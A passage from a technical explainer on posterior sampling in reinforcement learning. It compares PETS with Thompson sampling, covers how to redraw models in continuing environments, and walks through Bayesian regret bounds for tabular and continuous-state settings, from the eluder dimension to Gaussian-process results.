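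The TS in PETS stands for trajectory sampling, not Thompson sampling. With TS∞, each particle follows one function throughout its simulated trajectory, but the planner still looks for the action sequence that does best on average across functions, so Curi and colleagues class both versions of PETS as greedy exploitation. A Thompson sampling agent with the same ensemble would pick one network at the start of the real episode and use only that network whenever it replanned.

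We can distinguish the two by changing the corridor slightly so that the agent earns a guaranteed reward of 0.6 if it stays where it is for the whole episode.

| Method | Functions used in planning | Predicted endpoint after ten presses of A | Predicted reward of the best walk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | Average over all, anew at every step | Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 3.2 | About 0.001 | Stay |
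| PETS with TS1 | New draw at every step for each particle | Random walk, standard deviation 3.2 | About 0.001 | Stay |
| PETS with TS∞ | One draw per particle | +10 or −10, half the particles each | 0.5 | Stay |
| Thompson sampling | One draw for the whole real episode | +10 or −10, depending on the draw | 1 | Walk |

TS∞ correctly predicts the value of walking, but an agent that plans with it stays put in every episode, like the greedy agent in the safe-and-risky example. The Thompson sampling agent earns 0.5 on average in its first episode, learns what the buttons do whether or not it reaches the reward, and earns 1 in every later episode.

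Chua and colleagues found that performance depended far more on the choice of model than on how trajectories were simulated. Switching between TS1, TS∞, moment matching and other schemes made only minor differences. Their results don't show whether this holds for Thompson sampling, because every scheme they compared averages over the ensemble. They left directed exploration to future work.

### How long to keep a sample when nothing resets

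Drawing one model per episode requires an environment with episodes. A power plant or a data centre's cooling system runs without resets, so the agent has to decide when to redraw. Strens suggested keeping a sample for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Ortega and Braun proposed in 2010 that the agent redraw at every step in general environments. That thesis follows Strens and keeps each sample for the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps after which future rewards hardly matter.

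Without episodes, theorists measure regret against λ*, the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain. Regret after T steps is Tλ* minus the reward the agent has collected. Low regret is impossible in some environments. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, Osband and Van Roy describe an agent that must choose one of two rooms and can never leave it. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none, with no clue about which is which. Every method therefore has an average regret of T/2. To rule out such cases, theorems usually assume a weakly communicating environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

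Osband and Van Roy give three reasons why artificial episodes of a fixed length H do not work in general. If H is too short for the optimal policy's advantage to appear, the agent may never learn that policy. If H is too long, the agent goes too long without using new data. Each change of policy can also lose some reward, since the agent may be in a bad state for the new policy, and with a change every H steps these losses add up to an amount proportional to T. Optimistic agents avoid this with the doubling trick, starting a new episode only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which happens more and more rarely.

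#### A flaw in the obvious proof

The proof for the doubling trick does not carry over to posterior sampling. Let λ* be the best average reward in the true environment, λₖ the best average reward in the model drawn for episode k, and L the episode's length. With high probability, an optimistic agent's model has a best average reward of at least λ*, whatever the episode's length. Posterior sampling guarantees only that λ* and λₖ have the same expected value given the data at the start of the episode, so E[λ* − λₖ] = 0. If L depends on what happens during the episode, it depends on both the true environment and the sampled policy, and E[L(λ* − λₖ)] need not be 0.

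The note gives a counterexample with one state and one action, where the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The episode ends when the agent collects a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps. With probability 1/4 the true reward is 0 and the sampled reward is 1, and the episode lasts 1,000 steps. With probability 1/4 the true reward is 1 and the sampled reward is 0, and the episode lasts one step. Otherwise the two rewards are equal. Over the episode, the sampled model predicts on average 1000/4 − 1/4 = 249.75 more reward than the environment gives. The argument requires this difference to be 0. Ending the episode at the first reward of 0 instead would produce the same error in the opposite direction.

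Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári made this mistake in a 2015 proof for lazy PSRL, a version of posterior sampling. The counterexample refutes a step in the proof, but the theorem may still be true. Osband and Van Roy suggest treating it as a conjecture and note that such methods seem to do well in experiments. For practical use, they propose using a natural time period as an artificial episode where one exists, such as a day for a power plant. Another proposal is to redraw the model at every step but act on a running average of the draws, so that the model changes slowly.

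#### Two stopping criteria

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with an algorithm called Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE). It ends an episode as soon as either of two conditions holds:

1. The episode is already one step longer than the previous one.
2. The number of visits to some state-action pair has more than doubled since the episode began.

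The first condition fixes the proof by limiting each episode to at most one step longer than the previous one. The agent knows this limit when it draws its model, so the proof can use it in place of the unpredictable length L, and the equality between λ* and λₖ applies again. This substitution adds an error of at most 1 per episode. The second condition keeps the agent from relying on a sampled model after the data have changed much.

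The number of episodes in T steps is at most √(2SAT log T), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the second condition never applied, 100,000 steps would contain about 450 episodes, and the last would be about 450 steps long. The loss from switching policies therefore grows only roughly as √T. Ouyang and colleagues prove a bound of order BS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, on the Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret when the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. B bounds the span, which measures how much the starting state can affect an optimal agent's long-run total reward. The theorem requires a prior that allows only weakly communicating environments with a span of at most B. The agent does not need to know B or T.

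*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts TSDE to environments with countably infinitely many states, such as the possible lengths of a queue. When a stopping condition holds, the agent keeps its policy until it next returns to one fixed state, then draws a new model.

#### Redrawing at random times

Visit counts are of little use when the state is a camera image or a vector of joint angles, because the agent may never visit the same state twice. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) replaces both conditions with a random choice at every step, in which the agent draws a new model with probability p and otherwise keeps its current one. It plans with the discount factor γ = 1 − p, so a reward h steps ahead counts γʰ times as much as an immediate one.

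The two settings match because γʰ is the probability that the agent will still be using the same sample h steps later. The expected total reward between two draws therefore equals the discounted return that the planner maximised. The random times also avoid the flaw in the lazy PSRL proof, since the coin does not depend on the environment or the policy.

A fixed γ doesn't give low regret, because the agent redraws at a constant rate and its losses from switching grow in proportion to T. Xu and colleagues set the redraw probability at each step to p = √(SA/T), so the expected number of redraws grows like √T. In an environment with six states and two actions and T = 100,000, the agent redraws about once every 91 steps. If it does not know T in advance, it can apply the formula to a series of periods that double in length. Xu and colleagues prove a Bayesian regret bound of order τS√(AT), again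 up to logarithmic factors, where τ bounds how far the optimal policy's expected total reward over any number of steps can differ from that number times its long-run average. This matches the bound for TSDE, with τ in place of B.

In the corridor, the agent keeps a newly drawn sample for at least ten moves with probability γ⁹. This is 91% for γ = 0.99, 39% for γ = 0.9 and 0.2% for γ = 0.5, so the choice of γ determines how long a plan the agent can usually finish. Random redrawing needs no table of visits, so it is easy to combine with a learned dynamics function. However, the regret bound covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

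## The regret guarantee for finite state spaces

Theorists understand posterior sampling best in the tabular case, where the sets of states and actions are finite. A model is then a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and average rewards r(s, a). Throughout, each reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps earns at most H. The agent's total loss grows roughly like the square root of the number of episodes, and a proof from September 2026 established that posterior sampling attains the best rate any algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors.

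### Regret and Bayesian regret

Let M* be the true environment, and let J(M, π) be the return of policy π as before, with the whole environment model M in place of the dynamics f. The regret of episode k is the reward the agent loses by following πₖ instead of the optimal policy π*:

Δₖ = J(M*, π*) − J(M*, πₖ)

The regret over K episodes is the sum of these losses, and the Bayesian regret is its expected value when M* comes from the agent's own prior:

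BayesRegret(K) = E[ Σₖ Δₖ ], with k running from 1 to K.

The expectation averages over the true environment, the agent's random draws, and the random rewards and transitions. The agent can do badly in a few environments and still have small average regret, so a Bayesian bound is weaker than one that holds in every environment.

An agent that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes K. In the safe-and-risky example, the greedy agent loses 0.08 per episode on average, or 80,000 over a million episodes. If regret grows like √K instead, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so running four times as many episodes doubles the total regret and halves the average loss.

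### From regret to prediction errors

Δₖ is hard to bound because it depends on the optimal policy π*, which the agent may never have followed. Its data may therefore provide little information about J(M*, π*). Osband and colleagues removed π* from the calculation in four steps.

**Step 1: equal distributions.** Given the data so far, the true model M* and the sampled model Mₖ have the same distribution, which is also the reason for probability matching. Any quantity that depends only on the model and the data therefore has the same expected value for both. One such quantity is the reward of the model's own optimal policy, so

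E[ J(M*, π*) | Dₖ₋₁ ] = E[ J(Mₖ, πₖ) | Dₖ₋₁ ].

The sampled model usually differs from the true one. In any one episode, its optimal value may be too high or too low, and these errors cancel only on average.

**Step 2: one policy in two models.** Adding and subtracting J(Mₖ, πₖ) splits the regret into two parts:

Δₖ = [ J(M*, π*) − J(Mₖ, πₖ) ] + [ J(Mₖ, πₖ) − J(M*, πₖ) ]

The first bracket averages to zero by step 1, so the expected regret equals the expected gap between the return of the agent's policy πₖ in the sampled model and its return in the real environment.

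The safe-and-risky example confirms this. In its first episode, the posterior sampling agent's chosen action is worth 0.68 on average under the model it drew but earns 0.56 on average. The gap of 0.12 equals the agent's expected regret. The greedy agent predicts 0.6 and earns 0.6 on average, so its gap is zero, yet its expected regret is 0.08 in every episode. A posterior sampling agent's regret always comes with prediction errors of the same average size, and the agent learns from those errors.

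**Step 3: telescoping.** Let Vₕ(s) be the average reward that πₖ collects from state s at step h until the end of the episode in the sampled model, and let Uₕ(s) be the same quantity in the true environment. With a = πₖ(s), the Bellman equations are

Vₕ(s) = rₖ(s, a) + Σ Pₖ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′)

Uₕ(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Uₕ₊₁(s′)

where both sums run over the next state s′. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

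Vₕ(s) − Uₕ(s) = eₕ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Uₕ₊₁(s′) ]

eₕ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) − r(s, a) + Σ [ Pₖ(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) ] Vₕ₊₁(s′)

The term eₕ is the error of the sampled model's one-step prediction. The remaining sum is the original difference one step later, averaged over the states to which the true environment leads. Applying the same equation to that difference, and so on until the episode ends and both values are zero, leaves only the one-step errors:

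J(Mₖ, πₖ) − J(M*, πₖ) = E[ Σₕ eₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

The expectation is over the path the agent takes in the true environment. Suppose a policy must make three successful moves in a row to earn a reward of 1, and gets nothing if any move fails. Each move succeeds with probability 1 in the sampled model and 0.9 in reality, so each has a prediction error of 0.1. The policy is worth 1 in the sampled model and 0.9³ = 0.729 in reality, a gap of 0.271. The agent always attempts the first move, attempts the second with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.81, so the errors weighted by these probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. Errors in parts of the table that πₖ never reaches do not add to the gap.

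**Step 4: errors shrink with visits.** After the agent has tried action a in state s n times, the observed frequencies of the S possible next states differ from the true probabilities by a summed absolute difference of about √(S/n). The value Vₕ₊₁ is at most H, so this changes the prediction by at most about H√(S/n). To bound the sampled model's error as well, the proof uses the set of all models this close to the observed frequencies. The set depends only on the data, so by step 1 the sampled model and the true model have the same probability of falling outside it, which is at most 1/K per episode.

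The rest is counting. The errors over n visits to one state-action pair are proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. There are SA pairs and HK steps in all. The total is largest when the agent spreads its steps evenly over the pairs, and it then comes to about √(SAHK), up to a constant. Multiplying by H√S gives the bound that Osband and colleagues proved in 2013 for any prior:

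BayesRegret(K) = Õ( S√(AH³K) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The agent updates its posterior only between episodes, so its visit counts lag by up to H visits, but the regret this adds does not grow with K.

### Why the agent needs no bonus

An optimistic agent must be designed to control the first bracket of step 2. Its proof requires the model it plans with to predict a value at least as high as the true optimum, so that the bracket is almost never positive. The agent must therefore search a set of plausible models for the most favourable one, or add a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. The designer has to calculate the size of the set or the bonus in advance, and if either is too large, the agent explores too much.

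Posterior sampling needs neither device because the bracket averages to zero without either. The set of plausible models in step 4 is used only in the proof, and the agent never computes it. Finding a tighter set would therefore improve the guarantee without changing the agent's behavior.

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) established this connection for bandits, so existing analyses of optimistic algorithms also apply to the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) state the general version for reinforcement learning. If an optimistic agent that plans over a set of models has regret at most B with high probability, and the proof of that bound follows the steps above, then posterior sampling has Bayesian regret at most 2B + 2.

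### The factor √S

In an environment with S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps per episode and K = 1,000,000 episodes, regret cannot exceed HK = 10 million. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the 2013 rate gives about 1.26 million.

Part of this comes from the conservative bound in step 4, which covers the prediction error for every possible value function at once. The agent needs only one number from each row of the table, the average value of the next state. If the value function were fixed in advance, the error in that number would be about H/√n regardless of the number of states, but the planner computes the value function from the sampled table.

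Osband and Van Roy dealt with this for independent Dirichlet priors. A Dirichlet prior keeps a count for every possible next state and adds one to it whenever that state occurs. The beta distribution in the safe-and-risky example is the two-outcome case. Independence means that data about one state-action pair do not change the beliefs about any other. Osband and Van Roy showed that under these priors the error spreads no more than a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about H/√n, even though the value function depends on the draw. This removes a factor of √S and gives a Bayesian regret of Õ(√(SAH³K)), or about 283,000 in the example.

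These figures are useful for comparing growth rates, not for predicting losses. With the constants and logarithms from the two proofs, the bounds are about 31 million and 13 million, both above the maximum possible loss of 10 million. The second bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 1.8 million episodes.

In experiments, the agent learned faster than either bound guarantees. Osband and Van Roy built chains of N states, for N up to 100, with N steps per episode. Only the policy that moves right at every step has a positive expected reward. They counted the episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1. The rate √(SAH³K) implies that this number grows like N⁴, but it grew roughly like N³. That matches a smaller rate, √(SAH²K), which they conjectured but could not prove. The theorem does not strictly apply to these chains, because they chose them to be hard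 for the agent instead of drawing them from its prior.

The extra factor √H arises because the proof treats a mistake at any of the H steps as though it could lose the whole value of the episode, even though an agent already in a worthless state has little left to lose. Osband and Van Roy also tested a variant that adds independent Gaussian noise to the value of every action at every step, with as much noise as their proof allows. The proof covers this variant too, and the variant's learning time did grow like N⁴. Some algorithms covered by the proof therefore do incur the extra factor, though posterior sampling itself does not.

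### A route through information

The next advance was to bound regret using the information the agent gains instead of visit counts. The proof uses the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain, which information-directed sampling minimises. If this ratio is at most Γ in every episode and the agent starts with I bits of uncertainty, then the expected regret over K episodes is at most √(KΓI), because the total information gained cannot exceed the initial uncertainty. However, a table of exact probabilities contains infinitely many bits, so applying the bound to it directly gives an infinite value.

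Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, group the possible environments so that, for any two in a group, the best policy for the first earns at most ε less in the second than in the first. The agent then only needs to learn which group its environment is in, which adds at most ε of regret per episode. This takes about SAH bits, up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics can differ from step to step.

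Hao and Lattimore introduced this construction in 2022, but their proof was wrong. The argument needs one representative model for each group, and they used a lemma that does not apply to show that such a model exists. Moradipari and colleagues instead use the posterior average of the models in the group, which has the required property. They also found a counterexample to part of Hao and Lattimore's analysis of linear models.

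The regret bound is Õ(λH√(SAK)) for large K. The factor λ, the value diameter, is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states at the same step, plus the range of a single reward, with the root mean square taken over the prior. It is at most H + 1, and at most D + 1 if the agent can get from any state to any other in D steps. In the example, the rate is about 984,000 for λ = 11 and about 268,000 for λ = 3.

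The bound requires a prior that treats the steps of the episode as independent of each other, and transitions as independent of rewards. Unlimited data must identify the true environment, and the optimal policy of almost every environment must visit almost every state-action pair at every step. An ordinary optimal policy fails this last condition because it takes only one action in each state. Moradipari and colleagues give an example that meets it, in which the agent is restricted to ε-greedy policies and every transition is possible. Regret then compares the agent with the best ε-greedy policy. The bound also includes an additive constant T₀ that depends on the prior. They give no formula for T₀ and warn that it can dominate the bound in practice.

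### The best possible rate, under any prior

The minimax rate is the best rate that any algorithm can guarantee in the hardest environment of a class. For tabular environments whose dynamics can change from step to step, it is √(SAH³K), up to logarithms. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved in September 2026 that unmodified posterior sampling reaches it for every prior:

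BayesRegret(K) = Õ( √(SAH³K) + S²AH² )

The prior may link any part of the environment to any other. For example, a slippery floor in one room can make a slippery floor in the next more likely. Earlier methods with a minimax guarantee changed the algorithm, for instance by making the samples optimistic.

The 2013 and 2016 results assume that the dynamics stay the same throughout the episode, so the agent has SA = 80 rows to learn instead of SAH = 800. The minimax rate for that case is √(SAH²K). Goo and Hong's method reaches it too, which confirms the rate Osband and Van Roy conjectured. The table gives the growing term of each bound in the example.

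| Year | Prior | Dynamics within an episode | Rate | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Any | Fixed | S√(AH³K) | 1,265,000 |
| 2016 | Independent Dirichlet | Fixed | √(SAH³K) | 283,000 |
| 2023 | Independent steps, with further conditions | Can change | λH√(SAK) | 268,000 (λ = 3) to 984,000 (λ = 11) |
| 2026 | Any | Can change | √(SAH³K) | 283,000 |
| 2026 | Any | Fixed | √(SAH²K) | 89,000 |

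The 2013 bound also applies to dynamics that change between steps if each combination of state and step counts as a separate state. This gives 200 states and raises the rate to 12.6 million, which is more than the agent can lose.

Earlier techniques could not establish this result. The optimistic algorithm UCBVI had a minimax guarantee by 2017, but the theorem that transfers guarantees to posterior sampling applies only to optimistic algorithms that plan over a set of whole models. UCBVI instead adds bonuses while it calculates values.

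The information route has a different problem. A bound for all priors that takes the largest Γ and the largest I separately can be loose, because the two maxima may come from different priors. In a variation on the eight-door example, suppose the agent enters one of eight rooms at random in each episode, and each room has eight doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. Under one prior, the winning door has the same number in every room. The agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, and Γ is about 1.41, as in the original example, so ΓI is about 4.2. Under a second prior, a separate coin toss for each room decides whether door 1 or door 2 wins. The agent starts with 8 bits, but a single guess reveals a room's winning door, so Γ is 0.25 and ΓI is 2. Taking the maxima separately gives 1.41 × 8, about 11, which is well above either product. The gap grows with the number of rooms and doors.

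#### The sampled table and its own values

Goo and Hong returned to the one-step errors. Leaving out the rewards, which are easier, the error at a visited state-action pair is (Pₖ − P)Vₖ, where Pₖ and P are the sampled and true rows of transition probabilities, Vₖ lists the optimal value of each next state in the sampled model, and the product sums over next states. The difficulty is that Pₖ and Vₖ come from the same draw. If the sampled model has too little friction, for example, it overestimates the probability that a robot reaches a distant state, and it may also overestimate that state's value because the robot can go further from there.

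Such a link can make the estimation error much larger. Suppose 20 next states are equally likely, values lie between 0 and 10, and the agent has 100 observations. If the values are fixed in advance, the average value computed from the observed frequencies has an expected error of at most 0.5. If someone chooses the values after seeing the data, giving 10 to every state that occurred more often than expected and 0 to the others, the expected error is about 1.7. The ratio between the two errors grows like √S, and the 2013 proof includes this factor at every step.

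The solution is to insert the observed frequencies p̂ between the two tables. With V* for the optimal values in the true environment, the error splits exactly into three parts:

(Pₖ − P)Vₖ = (Pₖ − p̂)Vₖ + (p̂ − P)V* + (p̂ − P)(Vₖ − V*)

For example, suppose one of two next states is worth 0, and the other is worth 8 in the sampled model and 6 in reality. The probability of reaching the second state is 0.7 in the sampled model, 0.6 in the data and 0.5 in reality. The error is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and its three parts are 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

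In the first two parts, each model is paired with its own value function. For the true model, this function is a fixed list of numbers, so its average can be estimated from the data without the factor √S. The sampled model requires the equal-distribution argument again. Goo and Hong define a test that checks whether a model's prediction of the next state's value, under its own value function, agrees with the observed next states. The test depends only on the data, so the sampled model fails it exactly as often as the true one, even if the rows are dependent under the prior.

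The bound on the third part still has an extra factor of √S, because Vₖ − V* depends on both the sampled model and the true model. But this difference shrinks as the agent learns, so the regret this factor adds shrinks too.

#### Adding up the errors

The size of each error depends on the variance of the next state's value. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so these variances add up over the episode to at most about H², plus terms that shrink as the agent learns. Assuming the maximum variance of H² at each of the H steps would give H³ instead. The variance cannot be that large at every step, because an agent in a state of low value has little more reward to lose.

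An error after n visits is about √(variance/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these errors is at most √(∑ 1/n) · √(∑ variance). The first sum is about SAH, up to a logarithm, and the second is about H²K, so the bound is about √(SAH · H²K) = √(SAH³K).

For the third part, the summed variance of Vₖ − V* is at most about 2H times the total of the prediction errors and the regret. This bound has no H² term per episode, so the factor √S never multiplies a term that grows with K on its own. The total error W then satisfies W ≤ a + √(bW), where a is the growing term plus S²AH² and b is about S²AH². This implies W ≤ 2a + b. Bounding the variances of Vₖ and V* separately would have left H² per episode, and the factor √S, about 4.5 in the example, in the main rate.

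The drawback is the lower-order term S²AH², which is 160,000 in the example, more than half of the growing term even after a million episodes. The growing term exceeds it only after S³AH = 320,000 episodes. The best possible bound is the maximum loss HK for the first SAH = 800 episodes and √(SAH³K) after that. Ignoring constants, the new bound is therefore clearly too high between about 800 and 320,000 episodes, and Goo and Hong do not close this gap. If the dynamics do not change within an episode, the lower-order terms total only about 24,000.

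The same variance argument applies to environments in which d unknown numbers per step determine the transition table through known features. If the rewards are known and deterministic, Goo and Hong prove a Bayesian regret of Õ(d√(H³K)), again for any prior. With d = 5, this rate is about 158,000 in the example. It does not depend on the number of states S, whereas every purely tabular bound is useless for continuous states because S is infinite.

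## Regret guarantees for continuous states

The tabular bounds grow with the number of states S, so they are infinite when states are continuous. A sharper proof cannot remove this dependence, because the best rate any algorithm can guarantee for tables, √(SAH²K), also contains S. A table treats every state-action pair as a separate unknown, so the agent learns nothing about a pair's neighbours by visiting it. In a continuous space the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its past visits don't help it.

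In a continuous state space, the agent can learn the dynamics f only if it assumes that the values of f at different state-action pairs are related, usually because f is smooth. An observation at one pair then also reduces uncertainty about f at nearby pairs. Regret depends on how many observations the agent needs to determine f at the pairs it visits, which researchers measure with the eluder dimension or information gain.

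Most of the tabular proof carries over to continuous states, including the steps that turn expected regret into a sum of one-step prediction errors. Only the step in which errors shrink with the number of visits needs replacing.

### The eluder dimension

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, measure how long an agent can go on being surprised. Take a class of candidate functions. An input z is ε-dependent on earlier inputs z₁, …, zₙ if, for every two functions f and f̃ in the class,

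Σᵢ ‖f(zᵢ) − f̃(zᵢ)‖² ≤ ε² implies ‖f(z) − f̃(z)‖ ≤ ε.

An input z is ε-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all of those inputs and still differ by more than ε at z. The eluder dimension at precision ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it.

In the eight-door problem, the class contains eight functions, each equal to 1 at one door and 0 at the others. After six failures, two functions remain, and they give different values for the seventh door. After a seventh failure, only one remains, so the reward behind the eighth door is already known. The eluder dimension is therefore 7, which is also the most mistakes posterior sampling can make in this problem. Predicting the reward behind a randomly chosen door is much easier, since "no reward" is right seven times in eight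 without any data. Standard measures of complexity for prediction therefore do not show how hard a class is to explore.

The eluder dimension is never more than the number of possible inputs. For functions that are linear in p known features and have n outputs, it is about np up to logarithms, however many states there are. If the agent knows the rewards, Osband and Van Roy's bound for posterior sampling is

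BayesRegret = Õ( E[L] σ √(d_K d_E T) ).

Here d_E is the eluder dimension at precision 1/T, σ is the size of the noise, and d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, which measures how fast the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows as the approximation becomes finer. The constant L bounds the effect of errors in the average next state. If that average moves by a distance δ, the optimal value of the rest of the episode changes by at most Lδ.

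### Information gain

With a Gaussian process prior, the information that T observations provide about f is

I = ½ ln det(I_T + K_T/σ²) = ½ Σₜ ln(1 + σₜ₋₁²(zₜ)/σ²),

where I_T is the identity matrix, K_T contains the prior covariances among the inputs, and σₜ₋₁²(zₜ) is the posterior variance at the t-th input before the agent observes its outcome. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, the first observation provides ½ ln 11, about 1.2 units. A second observation at the same input provides only 0.32, and ten there provide 2.3 in total. Ten observations at unrelated inputs provide 12.

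The maximum information gain Γ_T is the largest value of I over all choices of T inputs in a given region. It is unrelated to the information ratio Γ in the tabular proofs. Up to smaller factors, Γ_T grows like d ln T for linear functions of d variables and like (ln T)ᵈ for the squared exponential kernel. It grows faster for rougher kernels, because each observation gives less information about nearby inputs.

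Information gain takes over the job of the visit counts because it limits how much uncertainty the agent can meet. If the prior variance is at most 1, then

Σₜ σₜ₋₁²(zₜ) ≤ 2Γ_T / ln(1 + 1/σ²).

For the ten repeated observations, the variances sum to 1.27, below the upper bound of 1.92 that the same formula gives from their information of 2.3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the standard deviations over T steps is then at most a constant times √(Γ_T T).

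The eluder dimension and the information gain are closely related for functions in a ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). An RKHS is the space of functions generated by a kernel, with a norm that measures each function's roughness, and the ball contains the functions whose norm is below a fixed limit. *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (Huang, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proves that every ε-independent input adds at least a fixed amount of information, and that every input that adds slightly more than this is ε-independent. The eluder dimension therefore matches, up to constants and a logarithm, the critical information gain, the smallest k for which Γₖ ≤ ck for a fixed constant c. This is roughly the point at which new observations can no longer all be highly informative.

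The match does not extend to Γ_T itself, and bounds based on information gain and the eluder dimension can differ widely. Huang and colleagues compared two existing regret bounds for optimistic agents on kernels whose eigenvalues shrink like i^(−β), where a larger β means smoother functions. With d = 4 and β = 40, the information-gain bound grows as about T^0.61 and the eluder-dimension bound as about T^0.96. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several papers found eluder bounds too loose to reflect how much data a problem needs.

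### Bounds for kernel models

In *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018) use information gain to bound regret because the dimensions in Osband and Van Roy's bound can be infinite for kernel functions. They assume that f lies in an RKHS ball of known size, that the set of states is bounded, and that the constant L exists. They bound the regret of an optimistic agent and transfer the result to posterior sampling. When episodes are short relative to the information gain, the rate is Õ(LΓ√T), where Γ is computed over d_s·T observations because each transition reveals all d_s coordinates of the next state. In the tabular case this becomes HSA√T, which is √A times the 2013 bound.

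The factor Γ appears where √Γ would be better because the proof multiplies two quantities that each contribute √Γ. The confidence set around the estimated f is about √Γ posterior standard deviations wide, and those standard deviations add up to about √(ΓT).

The theorem also excludes the Gaussian process prior that practitioners use, because draws from it have no upper limit on their norm. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a separate theorem for that prior. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives the separate theorem's rate as L·exp(Γ_H)·√(ΓT), where Γ_H is the information gain of a single episode. The exponential factor appears because the agent updates its posterior only between episodes. By the end of an episode, its standard deviation at some input can be up to exp(Γ_H) times what it would be with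 all the data. For an episode with ten unrelated inputs and 12 units of information, the factor is about 160,000. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem also requires a kernel that is four times differentiable and a bounded set of states, although Gaussian noise can push the state anywhere.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (Fan and Ming, 2021) removes the Lipschitz constant L of the future value function from the regret bound. L can grow exponentially with the episode length H. If the true dynamics are s′ = 1.5s, for example, a small error in the state is about 3,300 times larger after 20 steps. Suppose every reward lies between −R and R, so that no value exceeds HR in absolute value, and that the sampled dynamics fₖ and the true dynamics f both add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If their average next states are a distance δ apart, the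 two distributions of next states overlap heavily when δ is small. The expected future value therefore differs by at most HRδ/σ, even if the value function is discontinuous. This replaces L with HR/σ, which is linear in H, but the bound becomes useless as σ approaches zero.

For linear kernels, Fan and Ming derived a regret rate of H^(3/2)·d·√T, where d is the combined dimension of the state and action, and they based the neural-network agent MPC-PSRL on the same analysis. Flynn and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof treats the true dynamics value f(z) at a visited input z as Gaussian given the data from before the episode. That would be correct for an input fixed in advance, but f itself affects which states the agent reaches. For example, if a car reaches the far end of a table only when f is unusually large along the way, then seeing it there makes large values of f nearby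 more likely. The proof is therefore incomplete, though the rate may still be correct.

With deterministic dynamics there is no noise to smooth the value function, so Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume smoothness directly. They require every value function V to be twice differentiable, with a gradient of size at most u_G and second derivatives of size at most u_H. A Taylor expansion then turns uncertainty about the next state into uncertainty about its value:

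|V(f(z)) − V(μ(z))| ≤ u_G β‖σ(z)‖ + ½ u_H β²‖σ(z)‖²,

where μ(z) and σ(z) are the posterior mean and standard deviation and β is the width of the confidence interval in standard deviations. With u_G = 2, u_H = 4 and β = 2, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.4 + 0.08, and one of 0.01 gives 0.04 + 0.0008, so the second term soon stops mattering. Their prior models the reward and the dynamics jointly, which lets the agent use correlations between them. The regret is Õ(√(KHΓ(KH))) with high probability.

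The smoothness condition is stronger than it looks because the optimal value, a maximum over actions, can have a kink wherever the best action changes, for instance halfway between two equally good goals. The rate has no separate factor of H, but u_G and u_H may grow with the episode length because a value sums the rewards over the remaining steps. In Bayrooti and colleagues' simulations on 200 environments drawn from the prior, the smoothest kernel gave the lowest regret. In two navigation tasks with a reward only near the goal, it did worse than the rougher kernels because its prior was too smooth.

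### Keeping the states in a ball

Flynn and colleagues removed the restriction to bounded states and closed the gap for a large family of kernels. Their agent knows the reward function, which is bounded, and the variance of the Gaussian noise. Its actions are bounded, and each coordinate of f is an independent draw from a Gaussian process with a bounded kernel. The kernel must also be Hölder continuous, which means that moving one of its inputs by a distance δ changes it by at most a constant times δ^α, for some α between 0 and 1. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels qualify. The Bayesian regret is

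BayesRegret = Õ( H√(γ_T T) ),

where γ_T is the expected information gain. It averages over the inputs that the agent really visits, whereas Γ_T assumes the most informative ones. An agent that has settled on a good policy keeps visiting similar states and learns little from them, so γ_T can be much smaller than Γ_T and is never larger.

| Source | Prior on f | Main further conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
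| Osband and Van Roy | Inside a class of finite eluder dimension | Constant L | L√(d_K d_E T) |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Inside an RKHS ball | Constant L, bounded states | LΓ√T |
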